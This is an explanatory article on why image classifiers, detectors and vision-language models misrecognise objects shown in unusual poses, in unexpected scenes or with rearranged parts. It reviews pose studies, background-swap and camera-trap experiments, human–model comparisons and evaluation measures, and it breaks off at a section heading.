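# Object recognition failures caused by unusual poses, unexpected scenes and rearranged parts

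## What is changed and how recognition is measured

In computer vision, object recognition means naming the objects in a picture. Programs learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs, and they do well on new photographs of the same kind. ImageNet, the best-known of these collections, holds about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. But a program that names an object correctly in an ordinary photograph can fail when someone turns the object over, puts it in an odd place or takes it apart.

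### Four changes to one picture

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) reported in *Strike (with) a Pose* that Inception-v3, a Google model of the time, very reliably labelled a school bus when it was upright on a road and viewed from the front, but failed to recognise the same bus when it was upside down or too close to the camera. An experimenter can make the easy picture harder in four ways, by turning the bus on its side, placing it upright in a living room, pasting an elephant beside it on the road, or cutting the photograph into squares and shuffling them.

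An object's pose is its rotation and position relative to the camera, each described by three numbers. Tipping a bus over changes its pose, and so does bringing it very close to the camera. A pose is unusual if people rarely photograph the object at that orientation or distance.

Moving the bus into a living room changes its context, which is everything in the image except the object to be recognised. The pixels of the bus itself can stay the same. The bus is then an out-of-context object, meaning one whose scene, position or size is rare for it.

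In object transplanting, an experimenter cuts an object, such as an elephant, out of one image and pastes it into another. The experimenter then checks whether a model finds the pasted object and whether it still finds the objects that were already in the scene, such as a bus.

Shuffling the squares changes configural shape, which is the arrangement of an object's parts. The wheels, windows and yellow panels all remain, but in the wrong places. Turning a bus on its side or putting it beside an elephant is a perturbation in the usual sense, a controlled change that doesn't change the true label. But a thoroughly shuffled bus may have a new true label or none at all, so the right answer is no longer obvious.

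Real photographs mix these changes. A bus that has rolled over probably lies in a ditch, so both its pose and its scene are unusual. Alcorn and colleagues separated pose from scene by rendering 3D objects against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere also creates abrupt edges that ordinary photographs lack.

### How a model turns an image into an answer

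An image classifier gives one label, with a score, to a whole image. It starts from the colour and brightness of each pixel and passes them through a series of layers. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes how pixel details give way, layer by layer, to more abstract descriptions, until the last layer yields a best guess. In an ImageNet classifier that layer produces 1,000 numbers $z_1,\dots,z_{1000}$, one per label, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

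$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The answer is the label with the largest $p_k$. The probabilities over the fixed list of labels always add up to one, and the list normally has no entry for "none of these", so even an unrecognisable picture gets a label.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Most detectors first produce many overlapping candidates, then delete those that overlap a higher-scoring box (non-maximum suppression) and report the remaining boxes that score above a chosen threshold. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) describes two ways this design lets surroundings affect a label. First, because boxes are rectangular and objects are not, each box includes some background. Second, the numbers a detector uses to describe one spot in the image usually depend on pixels well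 beyond the box.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and either generates text or scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP, a much-studied model of the scoring type, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both map their input to points in the same space, as *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) explains. To classify an image with CLIP, one encodes the candidate names and picks the one whose point is closest to the image's. Chat assistants that accept pictures are of the text-generating type. An encoder converts the picture into vectors, and a language model takes these and the question as input and generates the answer one piece at a time. The answer can therefore be influenced by what usually follows such a question in ordinary text, as well as by the picture.

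### What photographs teach

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it labels the training images correctly. The model can use any regularity that helps, including the many that come from how people take photographs. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D objects, notes that hardly anyone photographs a television while crouching on the floor behind it. Similarly, photographs of buses usually include roads.

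One way to measure how much a model relies on background is to remove the object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with plausible background and tested ordinary models on the results. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

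Context can still be a useful cue. In the same study, putting the objects on neutral backgrounds lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 points, so natural surroundings helped recognition. A cue becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions.

Objects predict each other as well. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) tests for this by painting one category grey throughout a dataset and looking for lost detections in the others. For models trained on captioned images, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would by chance:

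$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Suppose buses and elephants each appear in 1% of captions. If they appeared independently, one caption in 10,000 would mention both. If the actual figure is one in a million, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.01 and the PMI is strongly negative. A picture of a bus with an elephant is then out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, even though buses and elephants are each common in that data.

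### The contrast with tiny pixel changes

Most readers who have heard of fooled vision models will be thinking of something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a classifier labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

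Here $x$ is the image as a list of $m$ pixel values and $f$ is the classifier. The changes were close to invisible, and in one set of examples the classifier labelled every altered image "ostrich". The paper named such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but intentionally worst-case. Being worst-case matters as much as being small. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in random noise until people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Optimised changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they targeted to zero.

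Changes of pose and pasted objects are large and easy to see, and finding ones that cause errors often takes no optimisation. Alcorn and colleagues drew rotations and positions at random for 30 objects, and Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the resulting images correctly for the median object. Rosenfeld and colleagues slid a pasted object across a picture in small steps, also without optimisation. Search helps when the aim is to produce a particular wrong label. In the pose experiments, random search reached the target label in 78% of trials for the median case, and a gradient-based method reached it in 92%.

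An adversarial example, broadly defined, is any input chosen or altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, which includes a pose picked because it fools a classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore places pose experiments on the boundary between adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation. A bus that has really overturned is not adversarial, because nobody chose its pose to fool a model. These failures matter outside the laboratory because such poses occur without an attacker. As Alcorn and colleagues point out, a specially crafted pixel pattern is very unlikely to appear in front of a camera, but vehicles do end up on their roofs.

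The term "compositional" is similarly confusing. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) applies shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast and a rotation of the flat image in sequence, optimising the strength and order of the steps. Other attacks of this kind use different changes, such as blur. These attacks apply several filters to one photograph, which is a separate subject from putting familiar objects or parts into new combinations.

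### The measures

Accuracy is the share of images a model labels correctly. Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-scoring label, while top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring. Studies of changed images usually report the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from a control set, so their results depend heavily on which control they use.

An example with real numbers comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, who sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. The classifier ResNet-50 got 96.2% of the untouched photographs right. The experimenters cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes, and accuracy fell to 76.3%. Read naively, the wrong background costs 19.9 points. But they also pasted objects onto backgrounds from their own class,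 a dog onto the background of some other dog photograph, and accuracy there was only 82.3%. So 13.9 points disappeared while the background still suited the object, through imperfect cutting, odd placement and whatever else pasting does. The mismatch itself accounts for 6.0 points, less than a third of the apparent effect. (Slightly more, perhaps, since one random background in nine happens to come from the right class.)

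Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including CLIP, and found a fall of roughly 9 to 19 points between the best-matched and worst-matched backgrounds. Both conditions use pasted images, and the researchers warn against adding the larger gap between pasted images and the original photographs to this figure.

ObjectNet is a test set of everyday objects photographed in less typical ways, and its control is a separate dataset, ImageNet. ObjectNet's creators reported that models did about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, observes that ImageNet pictures often contain a single isolated object, while ObjectNet scenes seem to contain more. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports a solid improvement after cropping ObjectNet images to one object each. Part of the drop was therefore due to clutter rather than odd angles.

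Alcorn and colleagues first checked that Inception-v3 recognised their 3D objects from common viewpoints, which it did 83.23% of the time. This control rules out poor graphics as the main explanation for its 3.09% accuracy on random poses. It does not isolate the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied distance far more widely than the control views did.

In a forced-choice test, the person or model must pick one answer from a fixed list. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 11.1% with nine options and 50% with two. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it identifies both images correctly. With nine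 categories, this stricter scoring lowers chance to 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%.

Detectors need other measures, because a detector can miss an object, invent one, or put the box in the wrong place. Box overlap, also known as intersection over union (IoU), handles placement:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

A detection normally counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5, which *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives as a typical threshold. A box of exactly the right size, shifted sideways by half its width, has an IoU of only one third, so it would not count.

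Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a street scene has five objects and an experimenter pastes in an elephant as the sixth. The detector returns five boxes. Four are correct, and the fifth surrounds the elephant but is labeled "chair". Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is about 0.73. Accuracy is not useful here because it requires counting the non-objects that the detector correctly ignored, and an image contains an arbitrary number of those (*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, 2021).

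Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it tends to raise recall and reduce precision, so two studies that use different thresholds can report different values for the same detector. Average precision doesn't depend on a single threshold because it is the area under the whole precision–recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over object categories.

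### Two kinds of failure

A model can give the wrong label to an intact object, as when the bus on its side comes out as something else. It can also keep its label after someone has destroyed the structure that made the object what it was, and call the heap of shuffled squares a school bus. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, treat these as complementary. Write $D$ for the model's label, $o$ for the label a human judge would give, and $x^*$ for the changed version of an image $x$ that the model originally got right:

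- wrong label on an intact object: $o(x^*)=o(x)$ but $D(x^*)\neq D(x)$
- unchanged label on a destroyed object: $o(x^*)\neq o(x)$ but $D(x^*)=D(x)$

The model is too sensitive to an irrelevant change in the wrong-label case, and not sensitive enough to a relevant one in the unchanged-label case.

A failure in which the model keeps its original label is easier to overlook than one in which the label changes. If the correct answer for the shuffled picture is still listed as "school bus", the failure counts as a success and the model looks robust. Human judges are needed to expose it. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) disrupted the overall shape of objects while preserving local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before.

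Those networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, are long out of date, and newer models differ widely on this point. The paired images of Doshi and colleagues test it directly, because a model that gives both arrangements the same label always gets the pair wrong. One model with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet scored 23.61% on the pairs, while another with about 75% scored 77.78%.

Fixing one failure can worsen the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined models mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label under small pixel changes. They found changes within the guaranteed range that altered what human labellers called the image, but the models kept the old label.

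## Turning a familiar object to an unusual angle

To count a classifier's mistakes on rotated objects, Alcorn and colleagues needed pictures of the same object from every direction. Photo collections don't contain these, so the team used 3D models. They bought about 100 and kept the 30 best, which were 20 vehicles and 10 other street objects, such as a traffic light. Each model matched one ImageNet label.

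### Searching for a pose that fools a classifier

A renderer is a program that turns a 3D scene into a flat picture. Call the picture $R(w;\phi)$. Here $w$ stands for the six numbers of the object's pose and $\phi$ for everything the experimenters held fixed, including the object's shape and surface, the lighting, the camera and the background. If $f_t$ is the score that the classifier gives to some wrong label $t$, such as "snowplow" for a school bus, the aim is to find the pose that maximises it:

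$$w^*=\arg\max_{w} f_t\big(R(w;\phi)\big)$$

An attack on pixels can alter many thousands of numbers independently. This search has six to work with.

The simplest method is random search. A program samples each rotation angle uniformly from the full circle and each position uniformly from a permitted range, renders the image and records the label. It repeats this many times and keeps the pose with the highest score for $t$.

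A gradient-based search starts from one pose and improves it step by step. It needs to know how the score changes with each pose number, and ordinary renderers can't supply that slope because some of their operations have no usable derivative. Alcorn and colleagues therefore estimated it by finite differences. They moved one pose number slightly up and slightly down, rendered both pictures and compared the results:

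$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}\approx\frac{\mathcal{L}(w_i+h/2)-\mathcal{L}(w_i-h/2)}{h}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}=-\log f_t$ falls as the target label's score rises, and $h$ was 0.001. After estimating every slope, the program moved the pose a little in the direction that lowered the loss, and it did this 100 times. (It stored each angle as a cosine and a sine, since 359° and 1° are neighbours on a circle but far apart as numbers.)

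Both methods usually produced the targeted wrong label, the gradient method more often. But the targets for each object were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had already produced most often. Across the 30 objects, the classifier assigned 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels with confidence scores above 0.7. Most wrong answers scored lower, typically 0.21, compared with 0.41 for right answers.

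### What the 3.09% figure measures

Alcorn and colleagues summarise Inception-v3's median accuracy of 3.09% as failure on 97% of the pose space. But that percentage depends on the size of the pose space, which they chose.

The control views put the camera 4, 6 or 8 units from the object. The random poses spread the object evenly over 28 units of depth, so at least 20 of those units lie beyond the farthest control view. At the far end, the object looks at most two-sevenths as wide as in that view and covers at most about a twelfth of the area. At the near end, a patch of yellow metal can fill the frame. Only the object's centre had to stay in the picture, so part of the object could be cut off. Correct answers clustered at distances close to the camera. A person would probably fail to recognise the object in many of the remaining pictures too, and the researchers call assigning a label to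 an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

Rotation, as well as distance, must account for a good part of the failures on buses and fire trucks, because the same classifier did far better on ball-like objects across the pose space. A ball also shrinks with distance, but it looks much the same from every side.

In a separate experiment, the researchers took 100 poses of each object that the classifier had got right, then tried 100 random new values of one pose number while holding the other five constant. New values of pitch, which tips the object's nose up or down, caused errors in 83% of cases. Roll, which tips it onto its side, and depth each caused errors in 81%. Yaw, which turns the object as a turntable would, caused somewhat fewer errors, at 69%, perhaps because photographers walk around vehicles but seldom see them tipped over. Shifts across the picture caused errors in 42% to 49% of cases.

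The median smallest turn that produced an error, across objects and starting poses, was 8.02° for pitch, 9.17° for roll and 10.31° for yaw. The starting poses came from the small part of the pose space that the classifier handled correctly, and a random point in a small region tends to lie near its edge. The medians therefore don't show that a classifier misclassifies a bus turned 8° from an ordinary front view.

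The errors also carried over to other models. The researchers tested two other ImageNet classifiers on poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with a score of at least 0.9. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence that errors carry over, because AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong anyway. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 on 27.7% of the poses, which is better evidence of a common weakness because the two models would rarely agree by coincidence with 1,000 labels available. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it had categories for.

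Training on the bad poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. After AlexNet had trained on rendered poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects held back from training it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

### Rotation at a fixed distance

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), Abbas and Deny rendered 17 objects at a constant size to remove the effect of distance. They rotated each object about one axis at a time and placed it against two suitable backgrounds and one plain grey one, which gave 27,540 images. As a control, they used the same objects within 10° of upright. They chose only objects that ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy in that position.

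All 38 networks they tested did worse on the turned objects, with accuracy falling by 29.5 points on average. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large Google classifier trained on 300 million images. The largest was 45.5 points. Rotation alone therefore lowers accuracy substantially, but much less than the 3.09% figure suggests, and the better networks of 2023 recognised most of the turned objects.

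More training data generally meant a smaller drop, with exceptions. SWAG, a family of networks that Meta trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat Noisy Student. Abbas and Deny suggest that the training procedure may explain this, since Noisy Student's training included randomly rotated and slanted copies of images and SWAG's did not. However, rotating a flat image can't reveal the underside of a bus, and Noisy Student was very robust to rotated images but less so to objects turned in depth.

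Accuracy was lowest at 90°. When a bus is tipped by 90°, the camera sees its roof or underside, which is roughly what a driver sees when an overturned lorry lies across the road. Some of these views are ambiguous. Abbas and Deny note that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. But they also give the example of a cannon at 90°, an unambiguous view that their best network mistook for a harp.

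Combining changes made matters worse. Turning objects about all three axes and also varying their size cut accuracy by between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and even the best network fell to about 75%. For most networks a simple product predicted the result:

$$P(\text{correct on both changes})\approx P(\text{correct when turned})\times P(\text{correct when resized})$$

A network that recognizes 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones should therefore recognize about 72% of objects that are both turned and resized. If the accuracies also multiply for further changes, five changes that each leave 90% accuracy would together leave 59%. A network can therefore do well on every test that changes one factor at a time and still be unreliable on a picture that is unusual in several ways.

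The effect was milder on real objects. Abbas and Deny sampled about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around household objects. The networks' accuracy on these frames was on average 5.2 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four of the networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy. But walking around an object doesn't show it upside down. Photographs that do include such angles, like those in ObjectNet, usually change the setting as well, so rendered images remain the best way to test the effect of rotation alone.

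### Errors close to correct views

Alcorn and colleagues offered two explanations for their results. Training photographs may leave out uncommon poses, or networks may be fragile even near the poses they were trained on. If missing poses were the only cause, a network trained evenly on every pose should not fail when an object is turned.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, built such a training set. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories, with the camera placed at random on all sides and upside-down views as likely as upright ones. All objects had the same plain material, and the background never changed, so neither could serve as a shortcut. The researchers then looked for errors among views that the same process could have produced, so none of these views were out of distribution.

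Their method, CMA-Search, works by trial and selection. (CMA stands for covariance matrix adaptation, an established optimisation technique.) It runs as follows:

1. Start from a view that the network classifies correctly, described by ten camera numbers.
2. Draw a batch of slightly different cameras from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current one, and render the object from each.
3. Stop if the network gets any of these views wrong.
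4. Otherwise, keep the views on which the network did worst, and move and reshape the distribution so that the next batch falls in their direction.
5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds.

The search method does not need gradients and can handle a bumpy loss surface. Starting from views that a ResNet-18 network classified correctly, it found an error in 71% of cases, after moving the camera by an average of 1.83% of its range. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, it found errors in 85% of cases, with an average camera change of 1.34%. Changing only the lighting caused ResNet-18 to fail in 42% of cases.

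These networks already made many errors on fresh test views, with ResNet-18 classifying 75% correctly and the transformer only 58%. When a quarter or more of all views fail without any search, a correctly classified view is likely to have a misclassified one nearby. The experiment therefore shows that covering poses evenly is not enough to prevent nearby errors at this scale of training, but not whether a much stronger network would have the same weakness. Madan and colleagues studied scale with a toy problem in which a network separates two clouds of random points. Nearby errors became rare with enough data, but going from 20 dimensions to 100 raised the amount needed almost a hundredfold.

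An error that occurs only at one exact camera position would matter little in practice, since no real camera would hold that position for long. *ViewFool* (2022) therefore searches for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints, and its objective rewards a wide spread. Instead of using purchased 3D models, it reconstructs real objects as neural radiance fields, which are small networks fitted to photographs of an object that can render it from new positions. Common classifiers were extremely vulnerable to the viewpoints it found, which also worked against models other than the one attacked. The researchers collected such views in a test set named ImageNet-V. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, 2023) turns the search into a training method. Ruan objects that ViewFool is slow and that it describes the bad viewpoints with a single bell-shaped cluster,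 when there may be several separate ones.

### People and models on the same images

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better people are than models by giving 24 people and 12 models the same images and questions. The researchers rendered objects from 51 ImageNet categories without any background, upright and in random rotations, and selected 147 images. For each image, people and models had to choose between two names.

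The five "pure vision" networks in the study were classifiers that took no text input. The other seven models were vision-language models, including chat assistants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each person saw an image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, then half a second of flickering coloured noise, then the two names. Afterwards the same people saw the same images and names with no time limit, and took about two seconds per answer.

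| Participant | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP (a successor of CLIP) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SWAG, the best pure vision network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of the five pure vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |

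With enough time, people identified rotated objects as accurately as unrotated ones. Rotation lowered the pure vision networks' accuracy by over 30 percentage points, on a test where guessing would score 50%. The VLMs varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash was about as accurate as people, while Claude 3 Opus, which is not in the table, scored 45.8%. A score below chance was possible because any answer outside the two options counted as wrong.

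The main caveat is how the researchers chose the images. They ran Noisy Student EfficientNet on 180 rotations of each object, then picked one rotation that EfficientNet got right and, where possible, one that it got wrong. The false option was one of its wrong guesses. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but other networks tend to make the same mistakes. The five networks averaged 80.0% on rotations that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong, which is little better than guessing.

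Hard cases made up nearly half of the rotated images, although EfficientNet failed on only about 14.5% of random poses in the earlier study. Weighting the two averages by that proportion suggests the networks would score roughly 76% on ordinary random rotations (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2). The selection therefore exaggerates the gap between people and networks, but the gap is still large. On the easier rotations alone, people scored close to 100% and the best pure vision network reached 82%.

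Gemini's result also needs some caution. Ollikka and colleagues say Gemini may have trained on pictures of the 3D models, because the models were available online. On the hard rotations, a different prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

The timing results suggest that people do extra work on a rotated object. Cutting the view to 40 milliseconds lowered their scores by about 8 points on upright objects and 29 on rotated ones. Ollikka and colleagues connect this to a 1985 experiment by Pierre Jolicoeur, in which people took longer to name a sketch the further it was turned from upright.

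It is still unclear what the extra time is for. Earlier brain research suggests that signals travel mostly in one direction through the visual system for about the first 80 milliseconds, after which feedback between areas begins. A burst of noise after 40 milliseconds could interrupt that feedback, or it could cut off the supply of detail before the brain has gathered enough. Ordinary classifiers have no such feedback and use the same amount of computation on every image, so adding feedback might help them. Gemini's score suggests that feedback like the brain's isn't necessary, unless prior exposure to the objects explains the score.

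### Comparing the mistakes themselves

People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds scored 69.8%, and the SWAG network scored 70.1%. These similar scores don't show that hurried people and the network work in the same way, because they could have failed on different images. Ollikka and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, which is how often two participants succeed and fail on the same images, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

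Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the two participants' accuracies. If their errors were unrelated, they would be both right or both wrong on a share of images equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

If the share actually observed is $c_{\text{obs}}$, error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each get 70 of 100 images right. By chance, we would expect them to match on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the images. If both are right on 49 and both are wrong on 9, they match on 58 and $\kappa$ is 0. If both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20, they match on 80 and $\kappa$ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If they fail on exactly the same images, $\kappa$ is 1. Accuracy is 70% in all these cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

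In the study, the networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with the errors of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. The difference is probably real, but it is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.0004 implies because the test compares pairs and each network appears in several of them. People's answers after such a brief glimpse are also noisy, which lowers their consistency with any other set of answers.

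Networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", probably because its legs resemble matchsticks, while most people saw that the overall structure ruled this out. People struggled with a jellyfish that, at a glance, had the shape and colour of a lampshade, but the networks identified it correctly, perhaps from the fine pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues infer from looking through such examples that people rely more on structure and networks more on detail, but they say a proper test would have to vary surface and structure separately.

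### Naming a turned object and judging how far it turned

Recent rotation tests for VLMs mostly measure whether a model can reason about a rotation, which it does not need to do to name the object. A person can recognise an upside-down chair without being able to say whether it has turned by 120° or 150°.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents OR-Bench, a benchmark of product photographs taken on a turntable at 5° intervals. Each question shows two views of one object and asks whether it turned or, in other tasks, how far. The 12 VLMs averaged 87.8% on whether the object had turned, and GPT-5.4, the strongest overall, scored 97.9%. GPT-5.4 fell to 53.1% on classifying the turn as small, medium or large, where guessing would give 33.3% and people scored 88.9%. It scored 34.6% on choosing the exact angle from nine options. People also found this hard, scoring 56.5%,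 but their errors were usually near misses, such as 30° for 45°.

The models' errors followed another pattern. In three open models that the researchers examined closely, 91.8% to 100% of the exact-angle answers were 0°, 90° or 180°. The answers stayed in that group when the researchers removed the pictures, which suggests that the models learned this pattern from text. The models' internal activations did contain some of the missing information, since a simple linear classifier trained on them classified turns as small, medium or large better than the models' own answers did.

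OR-Bench has no bearing on whether GPT-5.4 can name an overturned bus. Its objects stay upright throughout, and no question asks for their names.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating recognition from reasoning. It tested nine open VLMs on pictures that change meaning when turned by 180° and on character strings that become other strings, such as "NOW", which becomes "MON". Each model had to read the original, read the turned version, and predict the turned version from the original alone. MiniCPM-V-4.5, the best at predicting strings, read 95.3% of the originals and 96.5% of the turned versions correctly, but correctly predicted only 6.1% of the turned versions. Most of the other models showed the same contrast.

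On the pictures, the models named what the original showed in 56% to 75% of cases and what the turned version showed in 41% to 59%. This resembles the drop for rotated objects but doesn't measure it cleanly, because turning one of these pictures changes the correct answer, and the second meaning may be harder to see. When the researchers typed the strings as text instead of showing them as images, the models were still much worse at predicting the turned string than at reading it, so the prediction failure isn't purely visual.

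So a low score on either benchmark does not mean that current VLMs misname objects in unusual poses. Repeating the 2024 naming test on newer models would show whether they can match Gemini's near-human score, but neither benchmark does this.

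## Placing an object in an unexpected scene

Moving an object to a different scene can change the label it gets, even if the object's own pixels stay the same. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. The top label for cows in a pasture was "cow", with a score of 0.99. The top five labels for a photograph taken on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Another seaside photograph got "mammal" but not "cow".

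### Weighing the object against the scene

Suppose a photograph shows a brown shape at the edge of the sea, and the only candidate labels are "cow" and "boat". The shape's appearance favours "cow" by 20 to 1, meaning that cows look like this 20 times as often as boats do. The scene favours "boat" by 200 to 1, because the training photographs of such shores contain 200 boats for every cow. If appearance $a$ and scene $s$ are independent for a given label, the odds multiply:

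$$\frac{P(\text{boat}\mid a,s)}{P(\text{cow}\mid a,s)}=\frac{P(a\mid\text{boat})}{P(a\mid\text{cow})}\times\frac{P(\text{boat}\mid s)}{P(\text{cow}\mid s)}=\frac{1}{20}\times 200=10$$

The model predicts "boat", at odds of 10 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's softmax layer, although the classifier doesn't compute the two factors separately. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e^{z_{\text{boat}}-z_{\text{cow}}}$, so multiplying the odds by a factor adds its logarithm to the difference in scores. The appearance adds about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) to the score for "cow" and the scene adds about 5.3 to the score for "boat", so "boat" scores higher by about 2.3.

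"Boat" is a reasonable answer as long as new photographs match the training proportions, because ten out of every 11 pictures like this one then show a boat. But on a coast where farmers let cattle onto the beach and cows are as common as boats, the scene favours neither label, and the correct odds are 20 to 1 for "cow". A model trained elsewhere will still treat the scene as favouring "boat" by 200 to 1.

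The defence works best when the object is hard to see. A large, sharp picture of a cow should favour "cow" by far more than 20 to 1, perhaps by a million to 1, and then odds of 200 to 1 against "cow" from the scene should make no difference to the answer. So a context error on a tiny or blurred object may be a reasonable guess that turned out wrong, but the same error on a large, clear object suggests the model gives the scene too much weight.

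### Animals at new camera locations

Camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals, provide a natural test. Each camera stays in one place, so its background barely changes, and no photographer frames the animal. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained Inception-v3 on images that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. Then they tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same ten locations, and on images from nine locations that were absent from the training images but had the same species and were in the same region.

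| Share of images misclassified | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

In both rows, error at new locations was more than double the error at known ones. The odds example suggests this may be because each location has its own mix of species, so a classifier that associates a particular rock with bobcats gains accuracy at that camera and loses it elsewhere. Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the gap between known and new locations from 22 points to 11. That is consistent with this explanation, although cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large picture.

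The remaining 11 points may have little to do with background. Some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, and they photograph the animals from different angles. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a wildlife recognition model for new regions, still uses these images as a test and notes that poor light, motion blur and vegetation in front of the animals make them difficult. A camera-trap comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all the differences between locations, including background.

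Training on more pictures from the same ten locations hardly improved accuracy at new ones. On cropped images from new locations, accuracy was 80.6% after training on a quarter of the available pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a species needs about 500 training examples to reach a given error rate at known locations and 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. They read these numbers off lines fitted through widely scattered points, so the twentyfold difference is rough.

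Finding animals carried over to new locations much better than naming them did. An object detector's mAP fell from about 77% at known locations to about 71% at new ones, and the gap nearly vanished when the detector could use the most confident detection from a burst of up to five frames.

### Swapped backgrounds and household photographs

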